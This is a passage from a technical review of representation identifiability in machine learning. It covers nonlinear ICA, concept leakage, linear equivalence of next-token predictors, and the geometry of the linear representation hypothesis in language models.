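Imperfect interventions, which leave a factor partly dependent on its causes, are generally not enough to recover the factors. Suppose formality equals half the sentiment plus a random part e, and the interventions change only the distribution of e. A learner could then treat e as the second factor instead of formality and fit every data set equally well. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) identifies an exception, in which the intervention lets the factor take its full range of values whatever the values of the others.

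Even successful recovery may not show what an intervention will do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where perfect interventions identify a causal model up to order and scale, but the model is not valid for those same interventions. One needs further assumptions to use an identified model to predict the effects of changing a concept.

### Restricted mixing

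Single unlabelled observations can be enough if the mixing has a suitable form. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) assumes that the observation is a sum of parts, x = Σ_B f_B(z_B), where each part depends on its own block of factors. In a picture of several objects, each object might add its own part of the pixel values. If the functions f_B are nonlinear enough, a model of this form that reconstructs the data perfectly recovers the blocks, even when the factors are statistically dependent. The order of the blocks and an arbitrary transformation within each remain ambiguous. If a block contained both the position and the colour of an object, the result would separate that object from the others but not its position from its colour. A 2022 proof mentioned in the previous section instead restricts which factors influence which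 parts of the observation.

Another assumption is that the mixing nearly preserves distances. Preserving them exactly forces the mixing to be linear only if there are no more observed dimensions than factors. With more observed dimensions, it can be curved, just as a sheet of paper can be rolled up without stretching. Nelson and colleagues allow slight distortion. They assume that a network's outputs are identifiable and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Two training runs then give the same internal representation up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most c√(2L + L²)Δ, where c and Δ do not depend on the model. This bound grows quickly with L, and the square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving the order and signs of the coordinates ambiguous.

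This result concerns only agreement between runs. To conclude that the representation matches the true factors, Nelson and colleagues must also assume a similar limit on distortion in the process that generates the data. That assumption is hard to check without knowing the factors. An ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA matched some of the best existing methods on synthetic benchmarks. In a large model of cell images, the same procedure separated biological variation from differences between laboratory batches. These results show that the method can be useful, but not that text meets the conditions.

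### Labels for some of the concepts

Labeling one factor does not necessarily make the others recoverable. In the example with four equally common kinds of review, suppose training makes the first coordinate match a sentiment label s. The second coordinate could still be either formality f or the alternative from the previous section, the product sf, because both versions produce the same reviews with the same labels. In the second version, changing the first coordinate from 1 to −1 while keeping sf fixed turns formal praise into an informal complaint. The first coordinate still matches sentiment, but intervening on it also changes formality.

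Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) separate these two properties in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. A coordinate is consistent with a concept if the concept never changes while the coordinate stays fixed, and it is restricted to the concept if changing the coordinate changes nothing else. They prove that labels for a concept guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Labelling formality too would rule out the product sf. But if several concepts remain unlabelled, they can also be mixed with one another, as in the impossibility theorem.

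Trained networks often do better than this guarantee. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on simple shapes, with supervision for a single factor, and found a strong correlation between consistency and restrictiveness. They attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias and leave its cause as an open question.

Their theorem also assumes that the labelled coordinate equals the label exactly. Real concept units usually output a probability, which training on the label only pushes towards 0 or 1. For example, a sentiment unit could output 0.9 for informal praise, 0.8 for formal praise, 0.2 for an informal complaint and 0.1 for a formal one. A threshold of 0.5 classifies sentiment perfectly, but a later layer can also recover formality from the exact value, a form of mixed coordinates called concept leakage.

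Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed with handwritten digits that predicted concept probabilities can carry more information than the true concept labels. They trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a 4 or a 5, using data that contained neither. A second network then had to decide from these two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels for 4 and 5 were always "no", so they could give no better than 50% accuracy, but the probabilities gave 69%. Although the first network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, its probabilities carried information about the general shape of the digits, which the second network used.

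Leakage gets worse when the labelled concepts aren't enough for the task. In another test, the answer depended on three independent binary concepts, but only two had labels. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Predicting from the true values of the two labelled concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but a model with only two concept units reached 0.999 because the units also carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the unit didn't consistently represent that concept. In a separate test, removing correlations between the units' outputs also failed to prevent leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

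Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is desirable. For example, a model that uses only the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles if those concepts omit scales. He proposes training models to perform well even when a user sets all the labelled concepts to their true values, so that the extra information improves predictions without making the model ignore corrections. This is a good argument that leakage can be useful, but a unit that carries extra information still cannot serve as a measure of its concept alone.

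The same paper defines leakage in a way that allows for correlated concepts. Leakage occurs if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), meaning the representation of concept i contains more information about concept j than the true value of concept i does. If formality helps predict sentiment in the reviews themselves, that much shared information is not leakage.

### What a language model's training supplies

Language model training data contains rough counterparts to several of these additional observations, but the resemblance is not enough for the theorems to apply.

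| What the learner observes | Main conditions | What stays ambiguous | Possible counterpart in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that shifts the factors | Factors independent given the variable; nk + 1 suitable values | Order and separate transformations; a linear map if only Gaussian means shift | Source, date, preceding text |
| Pairs that differ in k factors | All other factors identical; comparisons isolate each factor | Order and separate transformations | Edits and paraphrases |
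| Sequences or actions with sparse effects | Enough variation; connections single out each factor | Order and separate transformations | Conversations, instructions |
| Data sets with interventions | Two perfect interventions per factor, or one if everything is linear | Order (within the causal graph) and separate transformations | Texts with randomly assigned properties |
| Single observations, additive mixing | Sufficiently nonlinear parts | Order of blocks; anything within a block | None obvious |
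| Single observations, little distortion | Limited distortion in the model and the data source | Rotation, reflection and shift; order and sign after ICA | Unknown |
| Labels for some concepts | Labelled coordinates equal the labels | How the remaining coordinates combine labelled and unlabelled concepts | Ratings and descriptions |

A large training corpus probably has enough contexts. With 10,000 concepts and two changeable properties each, the identifiable VAE would need 20,001 suitable values of u, and such a corpus has far more documents than that. The factors are less likely to be independent given the context. If angry customers on a review site write carelessly, sentiment and formality are correlated even within that site. The text would also have to determine every factor, but a review consisting only of "Fine" leaves its sentiment unclear.

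Another difficulty is that text is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended their theorem to discrete observations but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that the factors can be recovered from discrete data. Ordinary language models also have no component that makes the factors independent given the context, so the theorem would not cover their activations even if the data met its conditions. Time-contrastive learning is a closer match because it trains an ordinary classifier, and next-token prediction is a kind of classification. Next-token prediction also has its own identifiability results.

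When someone follows an instruction to make an email more polite, the original and the rewrite resemble a pair that differs in one factor, but other factors, such as length and directness, may change too. The rewrite is also usually an imperfect intervention on tone, because the writer still adapts the tone to the content. Researchers could get closer to a perfect intervention by choosing each text's tone at random before anyone writes it.

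Text also contains labels, such as star ratings or the phrase "she replied coldly". These labels teach a model to predict words, but they do not assign a concept to a particular coordinate, which the results on labelling assume labels do. The models of Madsen and colleagues learn from labelled concepts and so are closer to meeting this assumption, which makes leakage and the unlabelled remainder relevant to them.

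These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so language models that don't meet them could still separate concepts. The conditions also clarify how scale could matter. More varied training data could supply missing contexts, pairs or interventions, and so make more factors identifiable. If the data already meet the conditions, a larger network may recover the factors better by coming closer to the perfect fit that the theorems assume. The accurate classifier that failed to unmix its factors shows that this improvement is not guaranteed.

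## What next-token prediction determines about a model's representations

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. If two models make identical predictions, under a mild condition their final representations differ only by an invertible matrix. This result needs no assumptions about hidden factors, so it is easier to apply to real models than the theorems on nonlinear ICA. But without those assumptions, it only relates the models' representations to each other and doesn't show whether either model has learned the concepts behind the text.

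### From equal predictions to linear equivalence

A language model turns a context x, the text so far, into a final representation f(x) with M coordinates. (From here on, f stands for this function and not for formality.) Every token y has its own vector g(y), the unembedding, and the inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit. The probability of each token is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σₜ exp(f(x)·g(t)),

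where the sum runs over all tokens t. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of this form, which include GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same number of coordinates, gives every token the same probability in every context. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x). The two denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x). Because the probabilities are equal, this must also equal (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
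2. Do the same for M different tokens y₁, …, y_M. Make the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding differences in the second model the columns of L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If L is invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every context, because L and L′ contain only unembeddings.
4. If the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions, A must be invertible, since otherwise A f′(x) would stay within fewer dimensions.

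The assumptions in steps 3 and 4 make up the diversity condition, which requires at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates in its smallest version. Random initialisation also makes it practically impossible for the unembeddings to fall into a smaller subspace by chance. Roeder and colleagues instead assume that L and L′ are both invertible, which gives step 4 directly.

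The unembedding differences are related by the inverse transpose of A: g(y) − g(y₀) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y₀)). Only these differences matter, because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits for a given context equally. Conversely, multiplying the representation by any invertible A and the unembeddings by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves every logit unchanged. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) proves this for any model with a linear unembedding. Predictions therefore determine the final representation only up to linear equivalence.

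### Why predictions do not determine cosines

Suppose a model processes a customer review and represents sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). Its vocabulary has four tokens that could continue the review. A second model multiplies the first model's representation by the matrix A with rows (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), and adjusts the unembeddings to compensate.

| | First model | Second model |
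|---|---|---|
| Direction of sentiment | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of formality | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Representation of formal praise | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Unembedding of "great" | (1, 0) | (1, −1.33) |
| Unembedding of "awful" | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1.33) |
| Unembedding of "regards" | (0, 1) | (0, 1.67) |
| Unembedding of "lol" | (0, −1) | (0, −1.67) |
| Logits after formal praise | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

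After formal praise, both models give "great" and "regards" a probability of 44% each and the other two tokens 6% each. Their predictions also match after the other three kinds of review. But the cosine between the concept directions is 0 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. If we instead measure overlap between the unembedding differences, "great" minus "awful" and "regards" minus "lol", the cosine is 0 in the first model and −0.8 in the second. Other choices of A would give any value between −1 and 1.

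The predictions also do not determine whether concepts align with coordinates. In the first model each coordinate tracks one concept, while the first coordinate of the second model is sentiment plus 0.8 times formality. Lengths, Euclidean distances and principal components also depend on A. A measure of what the data determine must give the same value for f and Af. The log-odds between tokens meet this requirement, as does the accuracy with which an ordinary linear regression recovers a concept.

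The cosine also passes this test if we first transform the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The causal inner product, covered in the next section, is another correction of this kind. When the four kinds of review are equally common, the corrected cosine is 0 in both models. With the correlated reviews of the first section, where 90 out of 100 were either positive and formal or negative and informal, it is −0.8 in both. The correction makes equivalent models comparable, but the result still depends on the choice of texts.

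### Models of different widths

The proof above requires both models to have the same number of coordinates. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement and the diversity condition. The predictions may depend on only part of the representation, its projection onto the span of the differences between unembeddings. The model's effective complexity is the number of dimensions in this part. It equals the rank of a table of log-odds with one row per context and one column per token, so it depends only on the predictions. The paper proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates these projections, with a matching map for the unembeddings.

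Models that make the same predictions can differ in everything outside that part. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the first model above to store the length of the review, and set the third coordinate of every unembedding to 0. Another model with the same predictions could store a nonlinear function of the length there, or nothing at all. A linear probe would recover the length from the first model but not from the second. Hong constructs an extreme case in which one component of a perfect next-token predictor drifts at random without affecting the predictions, because the unembeddings give it no weight.

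A model that satisfies the diversity condition has an effective complexity equal to its width. Two such models with different widths therefore cannot make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem gives no linear map between them.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. Their main example is relational linearity. A model has this property if the representation of a text followed by a question about it is a linear function of the representation of the text alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions relevant to the answer. If the property holds for the question "Is the text written in English?", a linear reader applied to the representation of the text alone can reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after the question. They prove that either all equivalent models have this property or none do, as long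 as it involves only the part of the representation that affects predictions.

The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds between the first two words are the same multiple of the log-odds between the second two in every context. They are then parallel in every model that gives the same next-token probabilities. Outside that part, directions that are parallel in one such model need not be parallel in another.

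These results help explain why a linear property found in one model also appears in others, but not why it arises at all. They also have no connection to meaning, since, as the paper points out, the same kind of parallelism could hold between random strings of characters. The theorem requires predictions to be exactly equal, which even ideal training may not achieve. A model of limited width may be unable to represent the true distribution of text, and the formula for p(y | x) gives every token a nonzero probability even where the true probability is zero.

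### Agreement between training runs

These theorems establish what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, but not structural identifiability, because the proof does not involve the factors that generated the text.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real models approach this kind of agreement with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear maps that make two representations as correlated as possible. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers correlated more strongly with each other on about 2,000 sentences than three earlier layers did. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

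The experiment on photographs shows that wider networks agree more closely, but it doesn't show that they are more disentangled. CCA gives the same result whatever the matrix A is, so agreement could increase even if the networks' concept directions overlapped as much as before. The test on GPT-2 is slightly harder to interpret because it first reduced each representation to its principal components, which depend on A.

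Linear ICA can make this agreement stricter by choosing axes along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after ICA they agree up to the order and signs of the axes with error Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε.

They tested this on pairs of pretrained models with different random seeds. The figures below are average distances between matched representations, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space:

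| Pair of models | Best reordering | Best rotation and rescaling | Best linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement over a simple reordering for the language models, 40% for the image classifiers, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the other methods fit one model's representations to another's, whereas ICA chooses its axes without supervision. Still, for the language models, ICA left most of the ambiguity that it should in theory resolve.

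Even perfect agreement between runs after ICA would not show that the axes are concepts. In the example of the 100 correlated reviews, the difference between the sentiment and formality scores is 0 for 90 reviews and 2 or −2 for the rest, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. A version of ICA that selects axes with extreme kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) would return this difference as one axis and the sum of the two scores as the other. It would do so in every run, whatever the matrix A, so the runs would agree even though each axis mixes sentiment with formality.

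### Do the representations match the true concepts?

Replacing the second model with the data source can give a structural result. Suppose the true probability of each token is proportional to exp(z(x)·v(y)), where z(x) contains the true factors and v(y) is a fixed vector for each token. The source then has the same form as a language model, and the four steps above show that a model that fits it perfectly has f(x) = A z(x). The assumption that the source has this form is hard to justify.

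The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, assumes that each class scatters evenly around a centre. If all classes are equally common, this assumption gives probabilities of exactly the form described above. In next-token prediction, a class consists of all the contexts that a given token can follow, and these are unlikely to scatter around a single centre. For instance, the contexts in which the next word is "bank" would form at least two groups, one about rivers and one about money.

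Their simulations also show that recovery can be poor even when the assumptions hold. With 100 classes and 1,000 training examples, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors when there were five, but only 82.1% when there were 20. It explained 65.5% when there were five factors packed more tightly around their centres. Language models are trained on far more data, but that data presumably also has far more factors.

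Reizinger and colleagues found that linear probes on two image classifiers' representations of real photographs could predict most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as an object's shape or texture. Some properties, including brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels. These tests show that a linear probe can predict individual properties from a representation, but not that the whole representation is a linear map of a set of true factors, which is the theorem's conclusion.

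Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use assumptions that are closer to language. Their concepts are discrete and may depend on each other in any way, and a text need not reveal all of them. Let c stand for a joint setting of all the concepts, such as "positive, formal, past tense". The next token depends on the context only through c, so Bayes' rule gives, for every c,

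p(y | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | x, y).

Taking logarithms, averaging over c with weights p(c | y), and subtracting the same expression for y₀ gives

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + constant − R.

The constant does not depend on the context, and R collects the terms that contain p(c | x, y) or p(c | x, y₀). The left-hand side is linear in f(x), so if R is negligible, the representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the joint settings: f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b.

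Unlike the matrix in the earlier theorem, this matrix A cannot be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million joint settings, while a representation has at most some thousands of coordinates, so we cannot in general recover the probabilities of the settings from f(x). The current theorem also holds if we rename the concepts, so it does not determine which concepts are basic. For example, if we replace formality with the product of sentiment and formality, the same four joint settings appear under different names.

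The other difficulty is the claim that R is negligible. To make R small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together determine the concepts up to a small error ε. They also assume that p(c | y) differs only slightly between the tokens used in the proof, by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|. But these differences are also the weights in the sum that remains in the theorem, so the second assumption makes that sum small too.

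An example with a single concept shows the problem. Suppose half of all contexts are formal. A "weak" token occurs in formal contexts 60% of the time, and the reference token occurs equally often in both kinds. The table compares the true log-odds between these tokens with the sum in the formula as the evidence that a context is formal gets stronger. The last column instead uses two "decisive" tokens, one that occurs only in formal contexts and one that occurs only in informal ones.

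| Probability that the context is formal | Weak token, true change in log-odds | Weak token, change in the sum | Decisive tokens, both quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 4.60 |
| 99.99% | 0.18 | 0.92 | 9.21 |

For the weak token, the true log-odds level off once the context is clearly formal, while the sum keeps growing. Making the token even weaker reduces both numbers but not the relative difference between them. The relation is exact for the decisive tokens, where R is zero, but the theorem assumes the opposite situation. The argument is therefore most convincing for concepts that some next tokens reveal directly, such as the language of a text. The paper reports results consistent with the linear relation in simulations and in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. The relation may hold in practice for reasons other than those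 in the proof.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the joint settings with individual concepts, so that the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's values. Twenty yes-or-no concepts then contribute only 40 terms instead of about a million. This requires the stronger assumption that the context alone almost determines every concept. The assumption fails for a context like "The film was", which leaves the sentiment open, and language models often have to predict what follows such contexts.

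The renaming argument is more damaging here. The theorem's conditions concern all the concepts jointly, so if they hold for sentiment and formality, they also hold for sentiment and the product of sentiment and formality. But a representation that is linear in the log-probabilities of one pair is generally not linear in those of the other, so the conditions alone cannot establish both linear relations in any informative sense.

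According to the paper, recovering the concepts from the mixture is an ill-posed problem, since many different sets of concepts can produce the same representation. Its method favours solutions in which few concepts are active in any one context, though the paper warns that several such solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise. The method compared favourably with sparse autoencoders on several families of language models and in a test on 113 data sets. These results are evidence that the method is useful, but its preference for sparsity is an inductive bias that next-token prediction does not supply.

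### Earlier layers and nearly equal predictions

The linear equivalence theorem covers only the final representation, which the model multiplies directly by the unembeddings. But researchers often study concepts in the middle layers, where later layers could undo a nonlinear distortion as well as a linear one. Nelson and colleagues' result for these layers, described in the previous section, requires a limit on how much the later layers distort distances. They acknowledge that this limit is difficult to test.

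Even in the final layer, the theorem requires exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations if we measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training reduces this quantity to bring a model's predictions closer to the data. The paper's construction rearranges the classes in the representation space.

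Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into books, films, games and music. It represents the four kinds as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each class's unembedding vector is 10 times its representation. A second classifier is the same except that the positions of films and games are swapped. Both give a book review a 99.99% probability of being about books, and the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.0005. But no linear map turns the first model's representations into the second's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and book and game reviews are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

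The two models' predictions differ only in the relative probabilities of very unlikely classes. For a book review, the log-odds of film versus game are 10 in the first model and −10 in the second. KL divergence gives these differences almost no weight because the probabilities involved are so small. Lengthening the unembeddings reduces the divergence further without changing the representations. So on data with one correct label per input, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations.

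Nielsen and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed similarly well had substantially different representations, which they traced to a similar mechanism. Next-token prediction is less extreme, because text usually allows several continuations. But in any one context, most tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary have tiny probabilities, so models can disagree about many of them with little effect on the loss.

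A distance that compares log-probabilities gives these disagreements more weight. The 2025 paper defines one such distance and proves that if two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. The bound grows with M, so it is loose for a model with thousands of coordinates. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

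Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a related guarantee for a distance based on differences between logits. A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance if no probability is too close to zero, but they found this bound too weak to be useful in practice. They trained student networks to imitate a teacher on synthetic data and images. Students that minimised KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear reader could recover from the teacher. Students that minimised the logit distance preserved these concepts better. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee that a larger model is closer to any common representation, even up to a linear map.

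### Whether training favours a particular matrix

The freedom to choose A may matter less in practice than in theory. Two runs of the same training procedure share an inductive bias, which may favour one kind of matrix. If A is always close to a rotation, for example, angles between concept directions will be similar in every run, even though the predictions alone do not guarantee this.

Some evidence supports this. In the comparison of Pythia models above, the best rotation left an error of 0.150 and the best linear map an error of 0.131. If A were arbitrary and stretched some directions strongly, the rotation's error should have been much larger. Marconato and colleagues also note that researchers often see parallel directions when they plot the principal components of a representation, although large distortions in the part that does not affect predictions could easily hide them. They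 suggest that either the diversity condition happens to hold or training keeps the distortions small.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared how ten language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters order pairs of contexts from near to far. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 when distances were computed from the models' predictions and 0.61 when they were computed from last-layer activations. The activations agreed less than the predictions, as expected from the theory, but far more than they would if each model had an arbitrary A. Stretching the activations while leaving the predictions unchanged reduced the agreement.

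The architecture can also restrict A. Many transformers rescale the last vector to a fixed length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. If two such models make identical predictions on a sufficiently varied set of contexts, A must be a rotation or reflection once we divide out the learned numbers, because no other linear map keeps all those vectors at the same length. The angles between concept directions before the multiplication would then be the same in both models. But this argument again requires exactly equal predictions, and a small model and a large one do not make equal predictions. Whether cosines are comparable across sizes therefore has to be tested empirically, with several training runs at each size to separate an effect of size from the variation between runs.

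## Concepts as directions: the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its vectors. An early example came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern proved less regular than it first looked. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The idea still became a standard premise of research on language models. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

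Many measures of entanglement assign each concept a direction and compare the directions. Models with identical predictions can differ in the angles between these directions, so comparing models requires knowing what a concept direction is and which angles, if any, are meaningful.

### Three claims and how they connect

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that share the name:

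- Word differences: the unembedding of "queen" minus that of "king" is parallel to the unembedding of "woman" minus that of "man", and likewise for other pairs that differ only in gender.
- Reading: a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on representations, can predict the value of the concept.
- Steering: adding a fixed vector to the representation changes the concept without changing others.

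In the final layer, the formula for the logits connects them. Let u_G be the shared direction of the word differences for gender. Then

log [p("queen" | x) / p("king" | x)] = f(x)·(g("queen") − g("king")) = α f(x)·u_G,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. So if the claim about word differences is true, u_G is also a linear probe for the gender of the next word. A trained probe may differ from u_G, because it can exploit correlations in its training texts. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender might partly detect French, but u_G would not.

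Steering requires another vector, v_G. Adding c·v_G to f(x) changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αc v_G·u_G. It also changes the log-odds of a French word over its English translation by a multiple of v_G·u_L, where u_L is the direction of the word differences for language. Steering gender without changing language therefore requires

v_G·u_G > 0 and v_G·u_L = 0.

The second condition must hold for every concept that can vary freely alongside gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot switch to French and to Russian at once.

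### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the word-difference directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that the values of causally separable concepts are almost unrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French, for example, hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that v_G·g(y) and v_L·g(y) are uncorrelated when every token y is equally likely.

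Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The assumption then means that v_L·(Cv_G) = 0, and clean steering of language requires v_L·u_G = 0. Suppose the representation has M dimensions and there are M mutually separable concepts. Both Cv_G and u_G are then at right angles to the steering vectors of the other M − 1 concepts. Only one line has this property, so the two vectors are parallel, and v_G is a multiple of C⁻¹u_G. The argument doesn't determine the multiple, and Park and colleagues make the simplest choice, which gives the inner product

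⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹u′.

An equivalent model multiplies every difference between unembeddings by some invertible matrix B. This turns u into Bu and C into BCBᵀ, so the new inner product is

(Bu)ᵀ(BCBᵀ)⁻¹(Bu′) = uᵀBᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹C⁻¹B⁻¹Bu′
= uᵀC⁻¹u′.

In the previous section, two models with identical predictions had cosines of 0 and −0.8 between the word differences for sentiment and formality. Under the causal inner product, the cosine is 0 in both. In the second model, C⁻¹ also turns the difference between "regards" and "lol", (0, 3.33), into (3.2, 2.4). This vector points along (0.8, 0.6), the direction in which formality moves that model's representation. The causal inner product depends on the vocabulary but not on a choice of texts, unlike the earlier correction, which used the covariance of the representations.

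Because C⁻¹u_G is the steering vector for gender, ⟨u_G, u_L⟩ measures how much steering gender changes the log-odds for language. Orthogonality therefore means that steering one concept in the final layer does not affect the choice between two next words that differ only in the other concept. It guarantees nothing about steering in earlier layers or longer outputs.

The derivation requires as many mutually separable concepts as the model has dimensions, which is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues tested. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, no inner product can make all their directions orthogonal. For a small set of linearly independent directions, some inner product always makes them orthogonal, so experiments need to test whether the one defined by the matrix C⁻¹ does.

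Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, such as plurals, verb endings and capital cities, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, each pair's difference aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Under the causal inner product, the directions for most concepts were nearly orthogonal to each other. The direction from French to Spanish words also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", adding the steering vector for gender made "queen" the most likely next word but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king".

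In LLaMA-2, the causal inner product was clearly better than the ordinary one, although the ordinary one also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, perhaps because training happened to keep the covariance of the unembeddings close to uniform. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts, so raw cosines that are informative in one model can be misleading in another.

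### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. There is no word that stands to "dog" as "queen" stands to "king" and differs only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to features such as "is an animal". Making animals more likely should not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", so the vector for the feature must have the same inner product with every animal word. They prove that if a perfect linear representation exists, then in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary one, and with a suitable origin,

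ℓ_animal·g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise.

This gives the feature a length as well as a direction. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, becomes a polytope (a flat-sided shape) whose corners are the vectors for those values.

In a hierarchy, the theory predicts that ℓ_animal is orthogonal to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_bird, so moving from mammals to birds does not make a word any more or less about animals. ℓ_animal is also orthogonal to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, which represents what distinguishes mammals from animals in general. It follows that ℓ_mammal·ℓ_animal = |ℓ_animal|², which is positive, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. A score that averages cosines over all pairs of concepts would count this as entanglement, even though it only reflects that mammals are animals.

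Park and colleagues found the predicted structure in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their method requires single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to names that span several tokens by learning a linear map from an earlier layer's representation of the name (such as Babe Ruth) to a later layer's representation of the category (baseball player).

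### Orthogonality in high dimensions

Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the tests on concepts that should fail them. "Joy" and "sadness" were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed, and so were made-up categories of unrelated objects. Even random, untrained unembeddings produced orthogonal hierarchies and polytopes. The causal inner product contributes to this because using it is equivalent to first multiplying the unembeddings by C^(−1/2), which spreads them evenly in all directions. If there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, this step could make all tokens orthogonal to one another.

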